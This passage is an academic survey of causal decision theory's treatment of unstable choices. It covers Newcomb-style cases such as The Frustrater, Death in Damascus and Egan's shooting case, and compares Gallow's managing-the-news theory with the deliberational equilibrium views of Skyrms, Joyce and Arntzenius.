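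A more promising revision would admit any option that is best on the supposition that you choose *some* option, whether that one or another. K is best supposing you take L, and L is best supposing you take K, so both qualify, and V then ranks them above J. One-boxing is not best on any supposition, so it is still excluded. Both unequal boxes qualify, and V selects A. But this version goes wrong when the sensible choice is a safe option that is not best on any supposition.

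### The Frustrater and stable access

Spencer and Wells describe such a case, *The Frustrater*. You may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40, and you cannot randomize. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes to frustrate you. If she expected you to take one box, she put all the money in the other. If she expected you to take the envelope, she put $50 in each box.

No option is ratifiable. If you suppose that you take one box, the other looks better, and if you suppose that you take the envelope, both boxes look better by about $10. The envelope also never has the highest U. The two boxes together hold $100, so U(A) and U(B) always add up to $100 and at least one of them is $50 or more. CDT therefore recommends a box whatever your credences are, and you will probably find it empty.

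Spencer and Wells hold that you ought to take the envelope. They compare the case to a commuter's choice between two highways and a ferry. One highway is always slightly faster than the ferry and the other much slower, but which highway is slow varies from day to day. If commuters tend to think alike, whichever highway you pick is probably the slow one, so you should take the ferry.

The lexical rule with V gets this right, since V is $40 for the envelope and close to nothing for the boxes. Spencer and Wells prefer a different explanation, that maximizing U is required only when you have stable access to it. You have stable access when you are in a position to know that a particular option has the highest U, and would still be in that position on the supposition that you choose it. Without such an option, you cannot know both what you are going to do and that it maximizes U, so you cannot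 use U to guide your choice.

In Newcomb's problem you have stable access to U, so you must take both boxes, but in The Frustrater you don't, so differences in U don't affect what you ought to do. Spencer and Wells say you should then maximize the most causally fine-grained expected value to which you have stable access. Spencer later developed this idea into a general theory, on which you should maximize the best quantity that can guide you on the occasion.

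The stability requirement explains well what goes wrong in self-frustrating decisions, but it leaves CDT's advice unchanged in self-reinforcing ones. If your credence that you will take A is 0.2, you can know that B has the highest U, and supposing that you take B only makes B look better. You have stable access to U, so you ought to take B. By the same reasoning, if your credence is 0.8, you ought to take A. The requirement rules out advice that you could not knowingly follow, but someone who expects to take B can easily follow CDT's advice.

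Spencer and Wells make a point that could help defend this result. They argue that one-boxers end up rich because they usually choose in rooms that contain a million dollars. In The Frustrater, by contrast, everyone chooses in a room that contains $140, so when people take a box and end up poor, the room is not the reason. The unequal boxes are more like Newcomb's problem in this respect. People who take A choose in rooms that contain $96 on average, and people who take B choose in rooms that contain $64 on average, so much of the $36 difference in their winnings comes from the rooms. The comparison is imperfect, because one-boxers always leave $1,000 behind, while people who take A usually leave nothing.

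### Gallow's managing-the-news theory

A theory can set aside differences between rooms without depending on act credences. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, distinguishes two kinds of news that a choice can give you. The first is about what the world has already provided, such as a million dollars in the opaque box. The second is about how much your choice will improve on that. EDT counts both kinds, CDT counts neither, and Gallow counts only the second.

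When there are two options, you work out how much better *a* is than *b* on the supposition that you choose *a*, and how much better *b* is than *a* on the supposition that you choose *b*:

I(a) = U(a|a) − U(b|a)

I(b) = U(b|b) − U(a|b)

An agent should prefer the option with the higher figure. In Newcomb's problem, the figures are +$1,000 for taking two boxes and −$1,000 for taking one. For the unequal boxes, they are +$84 for A and +$44 for B, so everyone should take A. In Death in Damascus, the figure is −0.8 for each city if the journey is free. If the journey is costly, the figures are −0.9 for riding and −0.7 for staying, so everyone should stay.

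Gallow's examples are a version of Death in Damascus and a self-reinforcing counterpart, *Cake in Damascus*, in which a fairy godmother has left cake wherever she predicted you would go. Both predictors are right 90% of the time about people who go to Damascus and 60% of the time about people who go to Aleppo. If survival or cake is worth 10, Gallow's theory favours Aleppo in the Death case, where Aleppo scores −2 and Damascus −8, and Damascus in the cake case, where Damascus scores 8 and Aleppo 2. In both cases, what CDT recommends changes when your credence that you will go to Aleppo passes 0.8.

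Gallow cites Hare and Hedden's arguments against this feature of CDT without endorsing them, and gives other objections to it. Suppose you are 90% confident that you will go to Aleppo for the cake, but then decide on Damascus. According to CDT, your decision is irrational when you make it, but you are then required to carry it out. Or suppose there is one road to each city, and you begin by thinking that you are equally likely to take any road. Your credence that you will go to Aleppo is 1/2, and CDT recommends Damascus. Adding four equally good roads to Aleppo would raise that initial credence to 5/6, and CDT would recommend Aleppo instead, even though the number of roads should not matter if you care only about cake.

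The verdicts so far agree with EDT except in Newcomb's problem, but a small change to the unequal boxes makes the two theories disagree again. Suppose the predictor also gives $50 to everyone she expected to take B, whichever box they actually take. V(A) rises to $95 and V(B) to $99, so EDT now recommends B. The gift adds the same amount to both options on either supposition, so Gallow's figures remain $84 and $44, and A is still the better choice.

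With three or more options, pairwise comparisons can go in a circle. In one of Gallow's examples, P beats Q by 115, Q beats R by 80, and R beats P by 15. Gallow accepts the comparisons in order of strength and discards any that would complete a circle, so P ranks first, Q second and R third. In Gallow's version of The Frustrater, the envelope beats each box by 24. In Three Shells, with the payoffs above, K and L each beat J by 8. The theory gives the intuitive answer in both of these cases, which cause trouble for ratificationists, and its answers don't depend on your act credences.

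The theory's main drawback is that it sometimes recommends an option that is certain to do worse than another. In a second case from Spencer and Wells, $100 is in one of two boxes, and you may point to either box with either hand. Pointing with your right hand earns an extra $5, but the predictor, who again wants to frustrate you, is 90% reliable about right-handed pointing and no better than chance about left-handed pointing. Whichever box you point to, you would get $5 more by using your right hand. Spencer and Wells still think you should use your left, which is worth $50 on average rather than $15, and Gallow's theory agrees. Gallow replies that every option in this case passes up something you have reason to prefer, so that cannot count against the left-handed options in particular. Many causal theorists would rather reject the intuition that you should use your left hand.

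They can also object to the verdict on the unequal boxes, since a long record of taking B is evidence about where the money is. Gallow replies that what you initially expect to do is not always good evidence about the prediction. For example, if you follow a theory that gives your initial act credences no role, they may have nothing to do with what you finally choose or what a reliable predictor expected. This reply works for a person whose expectation plays no part in their choice, but it is less convincing when the predictor based the prediction on the person's record.

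## Deliberational causal decision theory: revising until the ratings settle

Unlike Gallow's theory, deliberational CDT gives your initial act credences a role in the choice. You first revise them in light of U, and you choose only when further thought would leave them unchanged. Skyrms developed the underlying model of deliberation in a 1982 paper and a 1990 book.

### How the loop works

Each round of deliberation has three steps:

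1. Your act credences give you evidence about the world, such as what a predictor did, and you adjust your credences in the dependency hypotheses accordingly.
2. You use the new credences to recompute U for every option.
3. You compare each option's U with the status quo, which is the average U of all the options, weighted by your act credences. You become more confident that you will choose the options above this average and less confident that you will choose those below it.

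The third step makes sense for someone who expects to choose by U and who, as Huttegger explains, treats an option's current rating as her best estimate of its final one. Skyrms also requires the changes to be gradual, so an option that falls below the average cannot drop straight to a credence of 0. Otherwise the man in Damascus could switch forever between being certain of riding and being certain of staying.

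Joyce gives one rule of this kind, which works when all the values are positive:

new C(a) = C(a) · U(a) / U(status quo)

### The shooting case with numbers

Joyce also gives exact figures for a version of Egan's shooting case, in which a hit is again worth 10 and a miss −10. The brain lesion affects 30% of the people in your position. Those with the lesion would miss, and 70% of them shoot, while those without it would hit, but only 10% of them shoot. So 28% of people in your position shoot. Your credence that you have the lesion should be 0.75 conditional on shooting and 0.125 conditional on not shooting.

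U(shoot) = 10 − 20C(lesion)

At the start C(lesion) is 0.3, so U(shoot) is 4, while U(refrain) is always 0. Plain CDT therefore recommends shooting at first. Egan thinks that refraining is the only rational choice, and EDT also recommends refraining, since V(shoot) is −5.

Let *s* be your credence that you will shoot, with the two conditional credences fixed. C(lesion) is then 0.125 + 0.625*s*, so U(shoot) is 7.5 − 12.5*s*. The table follows Joyce's rule from the starting point. The calculation adds 10 to each value to keep it positive, but the last column gives U on the original scale.

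| Round | Credence in shooting | Credence in the lesion | U(shoot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.28 | 0.30 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| Equilibrium | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |

At 0.6 the two options are equally good, so you have no reason to keep revising. If you had started at 0.9, U(shoot) would have been −3.75, and your confidence that you would shoot would also have fallen to 0.6. Plain CDT gave opposite advice to Mary and her twin, who stopped deliberating at different stages. If they both keep going, they end with the same credences and the same advice. In a case like this, deliberation therefore removes the influence of the starting prediction, unless you start with a credence of exactly 0 or 1.

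### Why you should wait for equilibrium

Egan assumes that your beliefs at the start of deliberation determine what you ought to do. Joyce denies that CDT implies this. He thinks CDT tells you how to *evaluate* your options given your current beliefs, and that you should act on the evaluation only if it meets two further conditions.

Full information requires your beliefs to take account of all the available evidence about what your acts are likely to cause, including evidence from your own deliberation. The other condition, which Joyce calls belief in rationality, requires that you be able to act on the evaluation while remaining confident that you will choose an option with the highest U.

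At the start of the shooting case, you fail both conditions. You have just worked out that shooting has the higher U. If you think you are rational, this is evidence that you will shoot, and so that you have the lesion, but you have not yet taken it into account. You are also 72% confident that you will refrain, even though you rate refraining as the worse option. Shooting has the higher U only while you think you will probably refrain.

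The demand for full information is hard to reject. If you already had the results of a scan for the lesion, nobody would say that you ought to shoot before reading them. Your own leanings are weaker evidence than a scan, but you can consider them just as easily. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, reports that Joyce later added an argument from within CDT. Considering this information has no drawback, so it initially rates higher than either shooting or refraining, and by CDT's own standard you should keep thinking. In Newcomb's problem, evidence from your leanings doesn't change the advice.

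Real deliberation takes time and effort, though, as Huttegger notes. Suppose someone has to act when her credence in shooting has reached only 0.35. Defenders of deliberational CDT can say that she is not yet in a position to choose well, but this does not help her choose. If they instead recommend the option with the highest U at that moment, as Armendt does, decision dependence returns for everyone who runs out of time.

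### Which beliefs should stay fixed

The equilibrium of 0.6 depends on keeping fixed your credences that you have the lesion given that you shoot and given that you don't, which Joyce calls free updating. As you become more confident that you will shoot, you conclude that you are more likely to shoot than most people, whether or not you have the lesion. By the end, your credence that you would shoot is 0.9 if you have the lesion and 0.3 if you lack it, compared with 0.7 and 0.1 for the population.

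Joyce leans towards what he calls constrained updating, where you keep the population figures and change the conditional credences instead. You reason that you are nobody special, so if you lack the lesion, your chance of shooting is still only 10%, however strongly you feel inclined to shoot. Deliberation then settles at a credence of 0.4 in shooting, where your credence in the lesion is again 0.5 and the options again tie.

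Both methods therefore permit the same acts, but they differ on which way you should lean. This matters because Joyce wants to explain why refraining seems better. He says CDT recommends neither act, only that you reason yourself into leaning more strongly towards refraining. If you updated freely, you would end up leaning just as strongly towards shooting, and Joyce admits he has no principled argument for ruling out free updating.

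### What you may choose at equilibrium

According to Joyce, someone who has reached equilibrium may pick any option that still has a positive act credence, because all such options have the same U. Her act credences now measure the strength of her motives for each option and are no longer plain predictions. So she may shoot or refrain, whereas Egan holds that she must refrain.

Plommer works through another of Egan's examples, in which Joyce's answer is harder to accept than in the shooting case. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Living in a world without them is worth 10 to him, and dying is worth −100. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 if he presses and 0.05 if he does not. With *q* as his credence that he will press, U(press) is 4.5 − 99*q*, so deliberation settles at a *q* of 1/22, or about 0.05. Paul is then almost sure that he will not press the button.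 Yet on Joyce's view he may still press it, and if he does, he will almost certainly die.

Joyce can reply that at equilibrium Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is only 1/11. At that credence, the small chance of a very bad outcome exactly balances the large chance of a fairly good one. Pressing would give him new evidence that he is a psychopath, but would not make him one. A causal theorist should accept this reply, but anyone who shares Egan's intuition will think it shows what is wrong with CDT.

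However, the intuition is not a reliable guide in every case. With Joyce's figures and free updating, Gallow's measure from the previous section gives −5 for shooting and −7.5 for refraining, so a theory designed to avoid decision dependence recommends shooting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ahmed also argues that Egan's analysis makes every option irrational when extended to some other decisions.

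### Regret and mixed decisions

In the shooting case, you can foresee regretting whichever act you pick. If you shoot, you will expect to miss, and if you refrain, you will expect that you would have hit. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee such regret, and calls this principle Piaf's maxim, after the singer of "Non, je ne regrette rien".

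He supports a related principle by comparing your better-informed future self to a friend. If a friend with the same initial beliefs and values as you learns something that she may not tell you, but she may advise you what to do, you should take her advice. Similarly, your present ratings should match what you expect your future self's to be on average. A follower of EDT violates this principle in Newcomb's problem, because she rates taking one box higher while knowing that she would rate taking both higher once she saw the contents, whatever they were.

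CDT satisfies that principle, but Arntzenius thinks it still has a problem with instability. His solution builds on Skyrms's model. Joyce lets you pick either act at equilibrium, but Arntzenius has you make a mixed decision, which gives each act a probability equal to your equilibrium credence in it. In the shooting case with free updating, you would decide to shoot with probability 0.6. This decision leaves your credences unchanged, so it seems to give you no reason to wish you had decided differently.

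Joyce thinks foreseeable regret does not count against a choice when every option would bring it. He also doubts that mixing would help. If you used a random device whose result was independent of the lesion, deciding to use it would give you no evidence about whether you have the lesion. At your initial credences, shooting outright would still have a higher U than any mixture.

Plommer argues that Arntzenius also miscalculates what mixed decisions are worth. Arntzenius takes the U of a mixed decision to be the average U of the acts in it, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an animal shelter is sending you two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to both be cats or both be dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a $100 bet that he is a dog. But if you have to bet on "dog" when Tom is a cat and on "cat" when Tom is a dog, you are certain to lose. The average value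 of the two fair bets is $0, but the combined bet is worth −$100, because Tom's species determines both which bet you make and whether you win.

A mixed decision has the same problem if the predictor can foresee its result. In another of Plommer's examples, an extremely reliable predictor has put $100 in whichever of two boxes she expected you not to open, and you get an extra $10 for opening the first box. Deliberation ends with a credence of 11/20 in opening the first box, when U is $55 for opening either box. Arntzenius's method therefore gives $55 for the mixed decision. But whichever box you open will be empty, so the mixed decision is worth only 11/20 of the extra $10, or $5.50. The same calculation makes deciding to shoot with probability 0.6 worth 0.6 × −5, or −3, while each act on its own is worth 0.

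Arntzenius could reply that some predictors foresee only the probabilities in your decision, not its result. Plommer accepts that averaging is correct in those cases. The reply is less convincing for a brain lesion or for Paul's button. If the result of a mixed decision were unrelated to Paul's mental health, his pressing the button would not be evidence that he is a psychopath, but the example stipulates that it is. Even where averaging is correct, Arntzenius's agent has to perform one of the acts, and may regret it as soon as she knows which one it is.

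Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's view because Joyce's main reason for seeking equilibrium, that your beliefs about your own choice should be consistent, doesn't rely on mixed decisions. But he thinks Joyce is wrong to also permit mixed acts, since they can be worse than either act alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both proposals because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

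### Self-reinforcing decisions

Deliberation has the opposite effect in the case of the two unequal boxes, and the starting prediction still determines the advice. If *p*, your credence that you will take A, starts at 0.2, B has the higher U. Under the same rule *p* falls to 0.13, then to 0.06, and continues towards 0, so you take B. If *p* starts at 0.5, U(A) is $50 and U(B) is $30, so *p* rises to 0.63, then to 0.81, and continues towards 1, and you take A.

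Deliberation even enlarges the disagreement. Suppose one person starts with a 0.33 probability of taking A and another starts with 0.36. Both are almost indifferent at first, rating the options about $2 apart. By the end, the first is certain of taking B and rates it $44 higher than A, while the second is certain of taking A and rates it $84 higher than B.

Joyce's conditions do not help, because someone who is certain of taking B satisfies both. She has no more evidence to take in, and she is confident of choosing the option with the highest U. The same is true of someone who is certain of taking A.

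A defender of deliberational CDT can say that the starting credence should itself be based on evidence, such as a record of taking B. Then two people who start in different places either have different evidence or have made a mistake about it. But this again lets a habit count as a reason for following it, and it gives no guidance to someone who has no evidence about herself. Gallow's point about the number of roads applies to her. If she divides her credence equally between A and B, she ends up taking A. But if she counts taking B with her left hand and taking B with her right hand as separate acts, and divides her credence equally among the three acts, her credence in A starts at 1/3, just below the tipping point of 0.34, and she ends up taking B.

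Another reply uses a principle that Joyce defended in 2007, that someone who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own acts to her prior evidence. Someone with a long record of taking B could then come to believe that she will take A. That belief would support itself, since it would make U(A) higher than U(B) and she would take A. Her starting prediction would matter less, but a belief that she will take B would support itself equally well. The theory would permit either box and give her no reason to prefer the equilibrium worth $90 to the one worth $54.

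The defender could add a rule to choose the equilibrium with the highest value. This rule would select A, and it would still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where that is the only equilibrium. It would also avoid the $1 shell in Three Shells, though in The Frustrater it would still lead you to a box instead of the envelope. But someone who starts at 0.2 could reach the equilibrium at A only by moving towards the option that she currently rates lower. Her reason would be that being certain of A would be good news about the money, and the main point of CDT is to avoid that kind of reasoning.

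### Deliberation in evidential decision theory

Deliberation can also change what EDT recommends. In Skyrms's model of evidential deliberation, your credences move towards the option with the higher V, and the more certain you are of your choice, the less it tells you about the prediction. Newcomb's problem then has two stable endpoints. Depending on your starting credence, you become either certain that you will take both boxes or almost, but never fully, certain that you will take one. So even EDT's advice can come to depend on what you expect to do.

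Huttegger changes one assumption, so that your choice becomes less informative about the prediction as deliberation goes on, whether or not you are close to a decision. Let *x* be your credence that the million is there given that you take one box, and *y* your credence that it is there given that you take both. V(two boxes) is higher than V(one box) once *x* − *y* is less than 0.001, because the extra $1,000 is a thousandth of the million. You may lean towards one box at first, but as the gap closes you start to lean towards two, and you end up certain of taking both, as CDT recommends. If the options tie along the way, Huttegger thinks you should keep deliberating, because there may be more to learn as long as your choice is still evidence about the prediction.

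This works only if the gap becomes small enough. Huttegger expects that to happen when someone acts with "integrity", meaning that her choice depends only on her credences, her values and her decision rule. If she thinks the predictor knows about some other influence on her choice, the gap may stay too large and she may take one box.

Khan finds less agreement in the version of Death in Damascus with a costly journey. Let *x* now be your credence that the book names Aleppo given that you stay, and *y* your credence that it does given that you ride. With the same values as before, V(Damascus) is *x* and V(Aleppo) is 0.9 − *y*, so staying is better when *x* + *y* is above 0.9 and riding is better when it is below.

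Khan considers what happens if *x* and *y* move towards each other at the same speed and meet at their average. Their sum never changes, so the conditional credences you start with determine the result. With the 90% predictor, *x* starts at 0.1 and *y* at 0.9, and you end up certain of staying, whereas deliberational CDT leaves you undecided, with a credence of about 0.44 in riding. An evidential deliberator would end up there only if *x* and *y* moved at different speeds and the deliberator's act credence reached exactly the right value just as *x* and *y* met. Khan considers these assumptions questionable and the resulting agreement forced.

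Khan's version of the model still has an advantage for opponents of decision dependence, because your starting act credence affects the result only when *x* + *y* is exactly 0.9. With the two unequal boxes, the same way of closing the gap leads everyone to A.

But it is not clear that the gap should close at the average. Khan uses the average because *x* and *y* both reflect how reliable Death is, so neither should count for more. Yet closing the gap at 0.5 leaves out the evidence an agent's own inclination gives her about the book. If the gap instead closed immediately at the credence she already has, as in the earlier metatickle example, EDT would depend on the starting prediction just as plain CDT does.
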